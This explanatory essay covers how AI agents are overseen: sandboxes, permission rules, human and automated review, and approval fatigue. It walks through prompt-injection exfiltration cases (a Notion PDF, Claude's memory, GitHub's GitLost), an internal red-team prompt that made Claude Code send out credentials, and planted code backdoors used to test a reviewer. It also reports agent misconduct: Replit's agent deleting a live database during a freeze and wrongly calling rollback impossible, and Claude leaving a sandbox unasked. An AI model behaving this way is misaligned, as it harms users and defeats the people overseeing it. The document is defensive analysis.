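Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide for developers, suggests a different limit for a research assistant that has to browse freely and fill in forms. The developer runs the browser in a sandbox without any logged-in accounts, gives the assistant no private information beyond the user's initial request, and tells the user how their data might be shared. A planted instruction may still mislead the assistant, but the assistant can't use the browser to read the user's mail.

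### Adding private mail and files

Suppose a scientist wants the assistant to compare published results with her own unpublished ones, which are in her files and in emails from colleagues. She adds a *connector*, a tool that links the assistant to an outside service such as a mailbox. Attackers could now steal private data. The mailbox also gives them another way to reach the assistant, since anyone who knows her address can send text for it to read.

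The assistant can leak what it reads even if it has no tool for sending email. In September 2025 Willison described a demonstration by Abi Raghuram in which a PDF caused an agent in Notion, a note-taking product, to disclose a client list through its web search tool.

The overseer now needs to know everything the assistant can read, which is hard to work out on an ordinary computer. In *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, Alpert (2025) complains that there is no good way to grant access to everything except the password manager, the bank and a few files of credentials. Most people also do all their work under one user account, so the boundaries between accounts don't help. A scientist who connects a single project folder can at least look through it first, which matters because a disclosure often can't be undone, as OpenAI reminds security teams in *Agent security in the enterprise*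 (2026).

Turning off web access while the private files are connected would close that route for theft. A milder limit would control which addresses the assistant may open. According to Willison, Anthropic built Claude's web tool to open only exact addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned. This rule is meant to stop a planted instruction from making Claude compose an address that contains the user's data.

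In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a gap in the protection and used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. The information came from Claude's memory of earlier conversations, and no mailbox was connected. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

### Adding a way to send or publish

The scientist may next want the assistant to email its summary to her co-authors or post it on the laboratory's website, which would let it act in her name. A planted instruction could then make it send fraudulent messages to her contacts. Even without an attacker, it could attach the wrong file or publish a claim that its source doesn't support. In the earlier steps, only she read the summaries, and she could throw away a bad one. Now other people may rely on a bad summary before she notices the problem.

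Someone therefore has to check the recipient, text and attachments before each message is sent. Limiting the assistant to writing drafts that a person sends removes the harm. Meta's guide also allows an assistant to message trusted recipients without approval, which saves work but still allows accidental errors.

Requiring approval before an agent sends a message doesn't stop it from reading sensitive records or disclosing them by another permitted route. For an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies, OpenAI's enterprise guide therefore advises limiting what the agent can read as well as what it can send. Such routes can be easy to miss. In May 2026, Willison reported that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email the user's own inbox without approval, and that these messages could expose the user's files to an attacker.

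People also approve things they shouldn't. Willison quotes a study published by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent. Partway through, one permission request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. A scientist who reads one email to a co-author may well be more careful than someone approving dozens of commands.

### Why the combination matters

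An attacker can steal data by planting instructions only if the assistant reads text the attacker controls, has access to private data, and has some way to send that data to the attacker. Willison named this combination the *lethal trifecta* in June 2025, and Meta turned it into a design rule that October. Under Meta's rule, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta's rule also covers attacks that damage a system without stealing from it.

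Removing any one condition blocks the theft, but each choice leaves different harms behind:

| What the developer removes | How, for a research assistant | Why the theft fails | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Allow only vetted papers and mail from trusted senders | The attacker's instruction never reaches the model | The assistant may send the wrong file or misreport a paper |
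| Private data | Connect no files or accounts, and keep no memory of earlier chats | The assistant has nothing private to give away beyond the question | A planted instruction may distort the answer or make the assistant submit forms and post spam |
| Outward channel | Use stored copies of web pages, and let the assistant send nothing | The data can't reach the attacker | A planted instruction may distort the answer |

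The logic holds only if the developer removes the condition completely. A trusted colleague may forward an attacker's text, and Willison calls the possible outward channels almost limitless, since even loading an image can send data out. Meta's rule also applies to a single session, on the assumption that a new one starts with an empty context window. If the assistant has persistent memory, a note saved while browsing the web can carry planted text into a later session with access to private files.

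Meta allows an agent to change its access partway through a session. The scientist's assistant could collect papers from the web, permanently give up its ability to communicate externally, and only then open her unpublished results. It would have used all three kinds of access, but it would never have been able to read private data and send information out at the same time. An instruction planted in the web material could still skew the comparison, so she would have to check the result against the papers.

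The rule would be unnecessary if models resisted planted instructions reliably enough. The best evidence that they are becoming this reliable is a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which Willison reported in August 2026. None of 720 attack attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, which decides whether to block an action instead of asking the user each time. Willison wants more independent confirmation before he relies on this result. The attempts came from 72 prepared scenarios, and even if all 720 had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%. A real attacker can also change approach after each failure. That risk may be acceptable for a scientist with ordinary notes, but removing the outward channel is safer for a hospital's records because the protection then doesn't depend on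 how often the model resists.

### Products that switch access off

OpenAI offers this kind of restriction as a setting called Lockdown Mode. It announced the setting for organisations in February 2026 (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*) and began extending it to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode limits browsing to cached content, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off file downloads and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks for the user.

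OpenAI's Lockdown Mode setting disables Deep Research entirely. OpenAI explains that it disables some features when it can't give strong guarantees about the safety of the data. A user with confidential files therefore can't have both the protection and the full research agent in the same chat. Cached pages are a partial substitute, though OpenAI warns in the setting's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, that search results may be stale or missing.

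Willison approves of Lockdown Mode because it uses fixed rules that don't rely on a model's judgment to cut the outward channel. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode, and it doesn't promise that the mode will stop every data theft. Instructions hidden in a cached page or an uploaded file can still get through and produce a wrong answer, so readers have just as much citation checking to do.

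Connectors are the difficult part. On personal accounts, the mode blocks live access to outside services and any write actions that conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable every connected app, and an administrator has to choose which apps and actions to allow. The help page advises against any action in an untrusted app. For trusted apps, it rates reading as medium risk, because an app that can't send data out can still supply the data an attacker wants. It advises administrators not to enable a write action unless only trusted people can see its effects. This test is sensible, but it requires the administrator to know who can see every shared folder and calendar that the assistant might change.

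The setting does not change memory or file uploads, and a personal user can turn it off for a single chat. It also does not affect network access in Codex, so a scientist who moves confidential data from a locked chat to the coding agent has to set that agent's limits separately.

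## A coding agent in a repository

Each added kind of access makes a research assistant harder to oversee, and a coding agent starts with one of the broadest kinds, a shell. In terms of its tools, it is therefore a general-purpose agent. Many teams supervise it anyway, mostly with procedures that programmers developed to catch one another's mistakes. These procedures suit an agent because it edits a *repository*, which holds a project's files and a record of every change to them. In a well-run project, a change to the repository doesn't affect customers until someone releases it.

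### One bug fix from task to release

Suppose an online shop charges for delivery twice when a customer corrects an address at checkout, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. A careful team would put the fix through the steps below, which draw on the precautions Timothy Lee lists in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI).

| Step | What happens to the fix | Oversight task it serves |
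|---|---|---|
| Separate branch | The agent works on a *branch*, a parallel line of changes, while the shop runs the main version | Stating the rules (the agent may write only here) and undoing (the developer can delete the branch) |
| Edits | The agent changes two files, and the version-control system records every changed line | Checking |
| Tests | Small programs place trial orders and compare each charge with the correct one | Stating the rules and checking |
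| Proposed change | The agent opens a *pull request*, which shows the old and new lines and asks the team to accept them | Checking |
| Human review | Another developer reads the change, then accepts it, rejects it or asks for corrections | Checking and stopping |
| Merge | An authorised person adds the fix to the main version | Saying who is responsible |
| Staged release | The shop gives the new version to 1% of customers before the rest | Checking and stopping |
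| Rollback | If complaints arrive, the shop returns to the previous version | Undoing |

Most of these rules govern how a change gets into the main version, not what the change does. The same branch and review requirements apply whether the agent fixes a delivery charge or builds a search page, so nobody has to write a new policy for each request. The tests are an exception, since someone has to decide what the correct charge is. An agent that can edit the tests can also weaken them, so the reviewer has a reason to read those edits first.

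A pull request shows what the agent changed but not what else it did. If the agent opened a file of passwords while looking for the bug, the changed lines wouldn't show it, and an overseer would need a log of the session. Rollback is also limited. It restores the shop's code, but if the faulty version overcharged 300 people, the shop still has to find and refund them. A staged release reduces the number of customers affected by such a fault.

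### Why blocking commands is not enough

A developer can't write a rule for each use of a shell, the way an airline can for each of its booking agent's functions, because a shell offers many ways to do the same thing. If the developer blocks the usual command for deleting a file, the agent can write a two-line program that deletes it. Dev Leader's *The GitHub Copilot CLI Permission Model* (2026), a guide to another of GitHub's coding agents, warns that a rule against one command doesn't cover the other ways to perform the same operation.

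What the shell can reach matters more. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, code that an agent writes can use whatever files, credentials and network connections its environment has. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how, after a prompt injection, an agent with a shell could search configuration files and logs for credentials, then upload them to the web or hide them in a public comment. GitHub's first precaution was to put the agent in its own container, an isolated environment, with a firewall between it and the internet.

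Oversight of a coding agent therefore depends on a closed workspace, changes that someone can reverse, and review before a change takes effect. The agent can run thousands of different commands inside the workspace without anyone having to foresee them, as long as the only thing that leaves is a proposed change that a person can read. The developer ignores most of the agent's actions and checks the result, whereas the airline's software checks every action. If something else can leave the workspace, or the reviewer doesn't read the change carefully, oversight is much weaker.

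### What GitHub and OpenAI allow by default

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent runs on GitHub's service and prepares pull requests there. According to *Agent execution limits and protections*, from GitHub's owner Microsoft, the agent can by default reach only the repository where it is working. It can push changes to only one branch and can't directly run commands in Git, the underlying version-control system. GitHub requires a person to review and merge the agent's draft pull requests, and neither the agent nor the developer who requested the work can approve them. The restriction on the developer matters in teams that require a second person's approval, because a developer could otherwise write code through the agent and then approve it as though someone else had written it.

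GitHub also controls whose text the agent reads. Only people with permission to change the repository can give it a task, and it never receives comments from anyone else. GitHub removes hidden characters, such as comments that don't appear on the page, before passing text to the model. A firewall limits the agent's access to the internet, though administrators can customise the list of allowed sites or turn the firewall off.

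Projects on GitHub usually run their tests through automated jobs called workflows, which may hold secrets such as the password for a live server. Running the agent's code in a workflow could therefore have effects before anyone has reviewed it. By default, GitHub doesn't start these workflows on the agent's pull request until an authorised person has looked at the code and approved the run. Administrators can switch this requirement off. The agent itself doesn't receive the project's workflow secrets unless someone adds them to its own environment, according to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*.

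Each saved change lists Copilot as its author and the developer who requested it as co-author, with a link to the session log, so an overseer can find out who started the work and what the agent did. GitHub also lets teams run the agent on a schedule or in response to events. It attributes that work to whoever set up the automation, so a developer's name may appear on a change they didn't expect.

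OpenAI's Codex has different defaults because it can run on a developer's own computer. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that network access is off by default and that the operating system enforces a sandbox, usually limited to the current project folder. Codex must ask before going beyond those limits. In the cloud version, each task runs in an isolated container. The container can use the network during an initial setup phase to download the software the project needs, before the agent starts work.

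These settings limit what Codex can do to a computer. The team's repository rules determine whether a second developer must read the fix before it reaches customers. If those rules don't require review, even a sandboxed agent's code can go out unreviewed. OpenAI also offers a mode named `danger-full-access` that removes the default file and network boundaries. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, when the company's own staff use Codex, it must stay inside the sandbox and may contact expected sites, but needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

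### Finding planted flaws

All of this gives the reviewer a chance to stop a bad change, but the reviewer still has to recognise one. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether stricter coding rules make bad changes easier to recognise. Winninger built a Python program of about 500 lines in two versions that did the same job. The constrained version declared exactly what kind of data each function takes and returns, used data structures that can't be changed once created, and stated the rules for each module (one file or section of a program) beside its code. The unconstrained version left most of this out and kept its rules in a separate file.

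Winninger specified 11 backdoors, hidden flaws that could cause harm later, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write them into both versions. All 11 passed the program's tests. The reviewer was Gemma 4 e4b, a small open model from Google. It examined each function separately, several times, with a different question each time, such as whether the code matched its description.

The best-known result is that the share of flaws found rose from 54.5% to 90.9%. But that comparison changes two things at once, because the reviewer in the better condition also had a documentation tool. The tool is a short program that extracts a description of the module and of the other parts of the program a function uses. With all four conditions side by side, the effect looks different:

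| Version of the code | Documentation tool | Flaws found (of 11) | Reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No | 6 (54.5%) | 100% |
| Unconstrained | Yes | 9 (81.8%) | 100% |
| Constrained | No | 9 (81.8%) | 88.9% |
| Constrained | Yes | 10 (90.9%) | 95.7% |

The tool alone helped as much as the constraints alone. Once the reviewer had the tool, the constraints led it to one more flaw.

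Even without the tool, the comparison combines the effect of the constraints with the effect of putting the rules near the code, as Winninger acknowledges. In the constrained condition, he showed the reviewer the module's written rules along with each function, so it had about 3,300 characters to read on average, against 1,300 in the unconstrained one. The three extra flaws it found there all broke a rule of this kind. For example, a function that calculates results for each category of question worked only if the questions arrived sorted by category, as they happened to be in the test data. In the constrained version, a note beside the code stated that the function accepts questions in any order, and the reviewer noticed the contradiction.

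The reviewer missed the same flaw in every condition, a line that silently dropped any record with a particular label. The line looked the same in both versions.

Because there were only 11 flaws, each one found changes the result by nine percentage points, and Winninger calls the experiment preliminary. An earlier attempt, with eight flaws and only one pass over each function, had the opposite result. The reviewer found five flaws in the unconstrained code without the tool and four in the constrained code with it, apparently because the reviewer stopped after the first obvious problem. The 90.9% figure therefore doesn't indicate how many flaws a real team would catch. The more useful finding is that the reviewer did better when it could see what the code was supposed to do. Human reviewers would probably benefit too, although Winninger didn't test any.

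Many of the constraints also work without the reviewer, because ordinary programs reject code that breaks them, whatever instructions the agent received. These programs resemble the airline's checks on cancellations, except that they check the code the agent produces rather than each action it takes. They can't establish that the code does what the shop needs, since all 11 flaws got past them.

### The load on reviewers

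Winninger's reviewer had as much time as it needed, but human reviewers often lack that time, and agents can produce changes much faster than people can read them. The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

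The company reached its goal. Among the 564 developers active in at least three months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI accounts for only part of the rise. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they estimated a gain of about 1.46 times from using the tools, though they caution that developers chose when to start. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause.

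Because the company also had more active developers, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left written comments on about 39% of pull requests at the start of the period and 21% at the end, while the share they approved without a comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra work by approving more without comment.

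When a reviewer approves a change without comment, the record is the same whether they spent an hour on it or ten seconds. The reviewer may still have read the code, since a good change may need no comment. The company can see from the merge who accepted the fix and is responsible for it, but can no longer tell from the record whether that person checked anything.

He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the rest to receive a human review. The AI-labelled pull requests attracted about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. The decline in human review was a company-wide response to volume rather than neglect of AI-written changes in particular. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label, and the company had begun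 to approve some pull requests automatically.

Evidence from open-source projects points the same way, with some qualifications. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related repositories from 224 organisations. The rate of human review stayed at about 80% for changes without traces of AI and was typically lower for changes with them, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the changes than on how they write them. The review rate fell below 30% for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people running many agents at once, but it was already about 50% for that group in early 2024, before agents of this kind were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person and an AI together were closed without explicit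 review. Among these, contributors with little prior stake in the code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much code people review and how closely, and to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. Any reduction in human review would then at least be deliberate. A change to the shop's delivery charge would probably still need human review, but a spelling correction in a help page would not.

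### What merge and revert rates can show

A manager at this company who looked only at the usual measures would have seen few signs of trouble. The share of pull requests that the company merged drifted down from 91% to 85%, and the share that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

The merge rate measures how often proposed changes are accepted. It would drop if agents produced a lot of work that reviewers rejected, so its stability is some evidence that they didn't. But the rate depends on the reviewers as much as on the code. If reviewers become more lenient or let software decide, poor changes get through and the rate stays high, so it can't be evidence that review is working.

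Reverts are better evidence because they come after the merge, when people have used the code. A sudden decline in quality would probably have raised the revert rate, and He and colleagues take the flat rate as evidence against such a decline. They also found that in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

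A revert, however, requires someone to notice a problem, trace it to one change and decide to undo that change instead of correcting it. An unexploited security hole doesn't lead to a revert, and neither does code that works today but will be hard to change next year. All 11 of Winninger's planted flaws passed every test and caused no visible trouble in normal use, so a company could have merged them without affecting either rate. The revert share also looks better than it is. At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, reverts per developer were about 1.4 times as high as before, and their share fell only because total pull requests had risen by more.

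A company would need a different measurement to learn whether its reviewers are catching flaws. It could plant harmless flaws, as Winninger did, and count how many the reviewers find, or it could have an expert re-examine a random sample of merged changes.

### Access beyond the repository

Version control protects the files it tracks but not a live database, where a deletion takes effect at once, without a pull request. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor building an application with Replit's coding agent, reported that the agent had deleted his live database. He had told it to make no changes during a code freeze, a period in which a team stops altering its software. The agent also told him, wrongly, that a rollback was impossible, but he recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases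 from live ones.

Separating the databases removes the agent's access to the live data, which Lemkin's instruction left in place. If an agent working on a copy deletes it, the developer can make another. The shop's agent can use invented orders to fix the delivery charge, so the shop has little reason to give it a password for the live system. The failure to restore the data immediately also shows that asking the agent how to recover is risky. The developer needs backups and a way to use them that doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

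Agents can also cross the boundary by reading. In July 2026 Noma Security disclosed a weakness it named GitLost in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a feature that lets an AI agent carry out repository chores such as answering *issues*, the public reports in which users describe bugs. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reported that someone with no account in an organisation could obtain data from its private repositories by posting a single issue in a public one.

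InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that the workflow Noma tested could read the text of an issue, reply with a public comment, and read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. It therefore had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the workflow as misconfigured, which suggests that narrower permissions would have prevented the leak. That is probably right, but read access to one repository too many was enough for the agent to cause harm without a shell or a live password.

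None of the protections for code changes would have caught this. The agent didn't propose a change, so there was no pull request to review, and its comment was public as soon as it was posted. A firewall that blocks outside sites doesn't help either when the data leaves through GitHub itself. GitHub had warned four months earlier that an agent could put secrets into public comments.

The Copilot cloud agent's defaults block the same attack in two ways, since the agent can't read other repositories and doesn't receive comments from people without write access. Agentic Workflows can have similar limits. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes one setting that lists the repositories an agent may read and another that hides content from people the organisation doesn't trust. With the second setting, an agent that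 sorts bug reports would miss those from newcomers, who may be the customers most likely to report the double delivery charge. A team that wants the agent to read those reports can instead block its access to the private repositories.

### Whether proposal and review are enough

Lee thinks arrangements like these can keep AI agents under control well beyond software. He is answering a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, who feared that competition would push companies, governments and armies to cut back on human checks. Lee replies that organisations already divide important decisions into proposal, review and execution. An architect designs a factory before anyone builds it, and a scientist submits a trial to an ethics board before recruiting patients. Agents can write the proposals while people keep deciding which ones to carry out.

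He puts more weight on limiting an agent's access than on approving every step. When he tried Claude Code, he often didn't understand the commands it wanted to run, and he soon gave it blanket permission for many of them. He thinks limited access is easier to apply to agents than to employees. An employee does many jobs in a week and needs access for all of them, but a company can start a new copy of an agent for each task and give it only the access that task requires. If the result is bad, the company can delete the copy and try again.

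Lee also considers agents that deceive their users. Researchers have produced such behaviour in tests that gave models conflicting goals, and he accepts that it may become a real problem. But organisations have long used checks to limit the damage from employees who put their own interests first, and he expects those checks to work on agents too. He sees no reason why greater intelligence would make review pointless, because a manager reviewing a proposal often knows things its author doesn't, such as what a customer said in private.

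A reader's comment below the article objects that these controls don't withstand highly capable systems. A sandbox works only if the agent can't break out of it, and approval works only if the agent can't persuade people to approve its plans. The agent may not need to trick anyone, because people may stop examining its plans after months of reliably good ones. The reader adds that Lee's argument depends on his doubt that superintelligence will arrive, a doubt he mentions only at the end.

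There is already some support for both parts of the objection. Winninger recommends isolation but treats containers as a weaker boundary than virtual machines, which imitate a whole separate computer. Programs can escape from carelessly configured containers, and even the stricter kind he uses has had known security flaws. Lee predicted that programmers would spend more time on review once agents took over routine coding. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people did review more changes in total, but the number of changes grew faster, and the company turned to automated review and silent approval. The volume of work was enough to weaken review without any agent having to persuade anyone.

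One company's experience doesn't refute Lee's argument, and this company had set a target for output but none for review. Lee also expects organisations to differ, with a hospital testing an update for months while a video game start-up might skip review altogether. His best argument for patience is that execution usually takes a long time. If a factory takes a year to build, a month spent reviewing the plans adds little to the total time. This argument is weakest for software, because a company can release a change minutes after approving it, so review accounts for most of the delay. A software company that wants Lee's safeguard has to hold back at least those of its agents' changes that could do serious damage until a person has read them.

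## One model family in three products with different permissions

The safeguards around a coding agent depend heavily on the repository, so it is hard to isolate the effect of its permissions. Three Anthropic products allow a rough comparison because they run the same family of Claude models with very different access. Claude.ai is a chat service that can also write and run code. Claude Code is a coding agent with a shell on the developer's own computer. Claude Cowork does general office work in a folder the user selects. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes how the company limits each product and where those limits failed.

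### What each product can reach

| | Claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork (original design) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The user's own computer, with a sandbox available | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
| What persists | Chats and saved memory, but no files in the container | Project files, settings and notes for the agent | The selected folder and a settings folder |
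| What it can reach | The container and any services the user connects | With the sandbox: files to read, the project folder to change, and no network by default | The selected folder, a list of approved network addresses and any services the user connects |
| Usual user | Anyone with an account | A developer | An office worker |
| Worst damage | Little beyond the session and connected services, unless code escapes the container | Without the sandbox, almost anything the developer could do at the same computer | Loss or theft of everything in the folder, and misuse of connected services |

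According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, new Cowork sessions now run by default in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and only existing desktop installations still run locally. A cloud session can open files on the user's computer only through the desktop app, and only in folders the user has connected.

An internal exercise in February 2026 shows how much access matters. A researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that look for a conflict with the user's wishes could not detect the attack, because the instruction came from the user.

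Going by Anthropic's descriptions, the same prompt would have failed in the other two products, even if the model had been just as likely to follow it. The container behind claude.ai doesn't hold the developer's credentials, and Cowork's virtual machine can't access them unless the user selects the folder they are in. In Claude Code with the sandbox on, Claude could have read the credentials file but would have needed the user's approval to send it anywhere.

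However, the three products also differ in their users and tasks, so if one had fewer accidents, nobody could attribute that to its permissions alone.

### Approval fatigue

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask the user before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. The company attributes this to *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows.

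The approval rate alone doesn't establish that, since most of the commands were probably harmless and deserved approval. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers provides better evidence. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. They also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than developers have in their own projects.

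Users also find ways to stop permission requests altogether. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover any program in Python or another programming language, which in practice allows almost everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among OpenAI's own staff, a sizable minority of whom allowed every command that began with the word "python".

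Some requests give the user little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. Of the 290 reports that the paper examined, 105 involved a problem with user review. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the user's files. (Some reports involved both.)

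Independent evidence also suggests that careful developers have this problem too. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer who relies on repository review may therefore still approve a command whose effects don't appear in the code. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited the agent's actions, so many would have trouble finding out later what they had approved.

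These are self-reports from volunteers, and they don't show how many of the approved actions were harmful. But they do make it risky to assume that a long record of approvals shows what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, and that software shouldn't treat it as permission to make the same decision next time.

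People seem more willing to object to larger proposals. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Many of the plan rejections may be about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that users read the plans.

### Why a firm boundary needs fewer approvals

If a person can't usefully check every action, the developer can limit what unchecked actions can do. Claude Code's sandbox, like the one in Codex, lets the agent work freely in the project folder. Claude needs permission only to change something outside the folder or contact a new network address.

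Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) first reported that permission prompts fell by 84% with the sandbox on, a figure that comes from Anthropic's own staff. It measures interruptions, and a sandbox that allowed everything would eliminate those. The gain in safety depends on what the sandbox restricts, and Anthropic argues that it has to restrict access to both files and the network. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out a stolen password, while an agent that could change any file might alter the system to gain network access.

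When both limits hold, the user no longer has to predict what each command will do. A command might still delete the wrong project file, but the developer can restore it from version control, and the command can't touch the rest of the computer. The few approval requests that remain are for actions that could do damage elsewhere, so they are more worth reading. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) contrasts this with "always allow" rules, which also reduce prompts but quietly widen what the agent may do. It adds that automatic approval inside a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

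Other developers report the same effect, though its size varies. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that sandboxed agents at Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. In OpenAI's own use of Codex, 9,280 of every 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and the other 720 would have needed a person's approval. The three companies' figures can't be used to rank their products, because Cursor counts how often agents stop, Anthropic counts prompts, and each company's result depends on how often its agent asked for approval before the sandbox existed.

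A boundary outside the model also has an advantage over training the model to be careful. Brooker points out in *Agent Safety is a Box* that people use agents because they find their own way around obstacles, so a limit inside the agent works against the quality that makes it useful. Brooker works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, which sells such controls, but the point doesn't depend on its product. Anthropic has seen Claude leave a sandbox to finish a task, though nobody had asked it to leave.

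### An automated approver for the remaining requests

Even with a sandbox, a long job can produce more permission requests than a person wants to answer. Claude Code's auto mode sends them to a second model instead, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Reading files and editing the project need no check. For most other actions, the second model makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into approving something. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

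Overreaching actions are those in which Claude does more than the user would have approved, such as using a credential it happened to find. The approver missed about nine of 52 real cases from Anthropic's staff, or 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The approver also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't clearly agreed to let Claude overwrite the branch's history. A better model may not resolve such cases, because the user's request is ambiguous.

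Whether 83% is good depends on what the approver replaces. In the experiment with paid testers, the approver blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers blocked 13.6%, so it is a large improvement for a user who clicks through every prompt. Anthropic concedes that it may be worse for a user who reads every command carefully, and advises against relying on it for high-stakes systems. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, quotes an engineer at Gusto who still checks each action by hand when Claude works on live infrastructure.

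Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, had similar results. Of the 720 actions that would have left the sandbox, it approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In a test, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overreaching actions, but Trębacz and colleagues invented the cases, which may be easier or harder than Anthropic's real ones. They found that attackers could mislead the reviewer, and they don't expect a system of this kind ever to give guarantees. Auto-review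 also never checks what the agent does inside the sandbox.

### Developers and office workers

Anthropic's reason for giving Claude Code and Cowork different boundaries is that their users can judge different things. Take this command, which an agent might run to tidy a folder:

`find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`

The command deletes every file ending in ".tmp" in the current folder and its subfolders. A developer can read it and decide whether those files matter. Most office workers can't, so asking them to approve it would make them responsible without giving them any control. Anthropic therefore put Cowork's code in a virtual machine, where the limits apply whatever the user clicks. The first version had no component that could grant an exception. In Claude Code, by contrast, a tired developer can approve a command that runs outside the sandbox.

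The paid testers rarely refused a dangerous command, so expertise is not enough. Office workers might do well if the requests were in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 plainly described actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

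| How participants controlled the assistant | Requests per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model let safe actions through and passed on the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set their own rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

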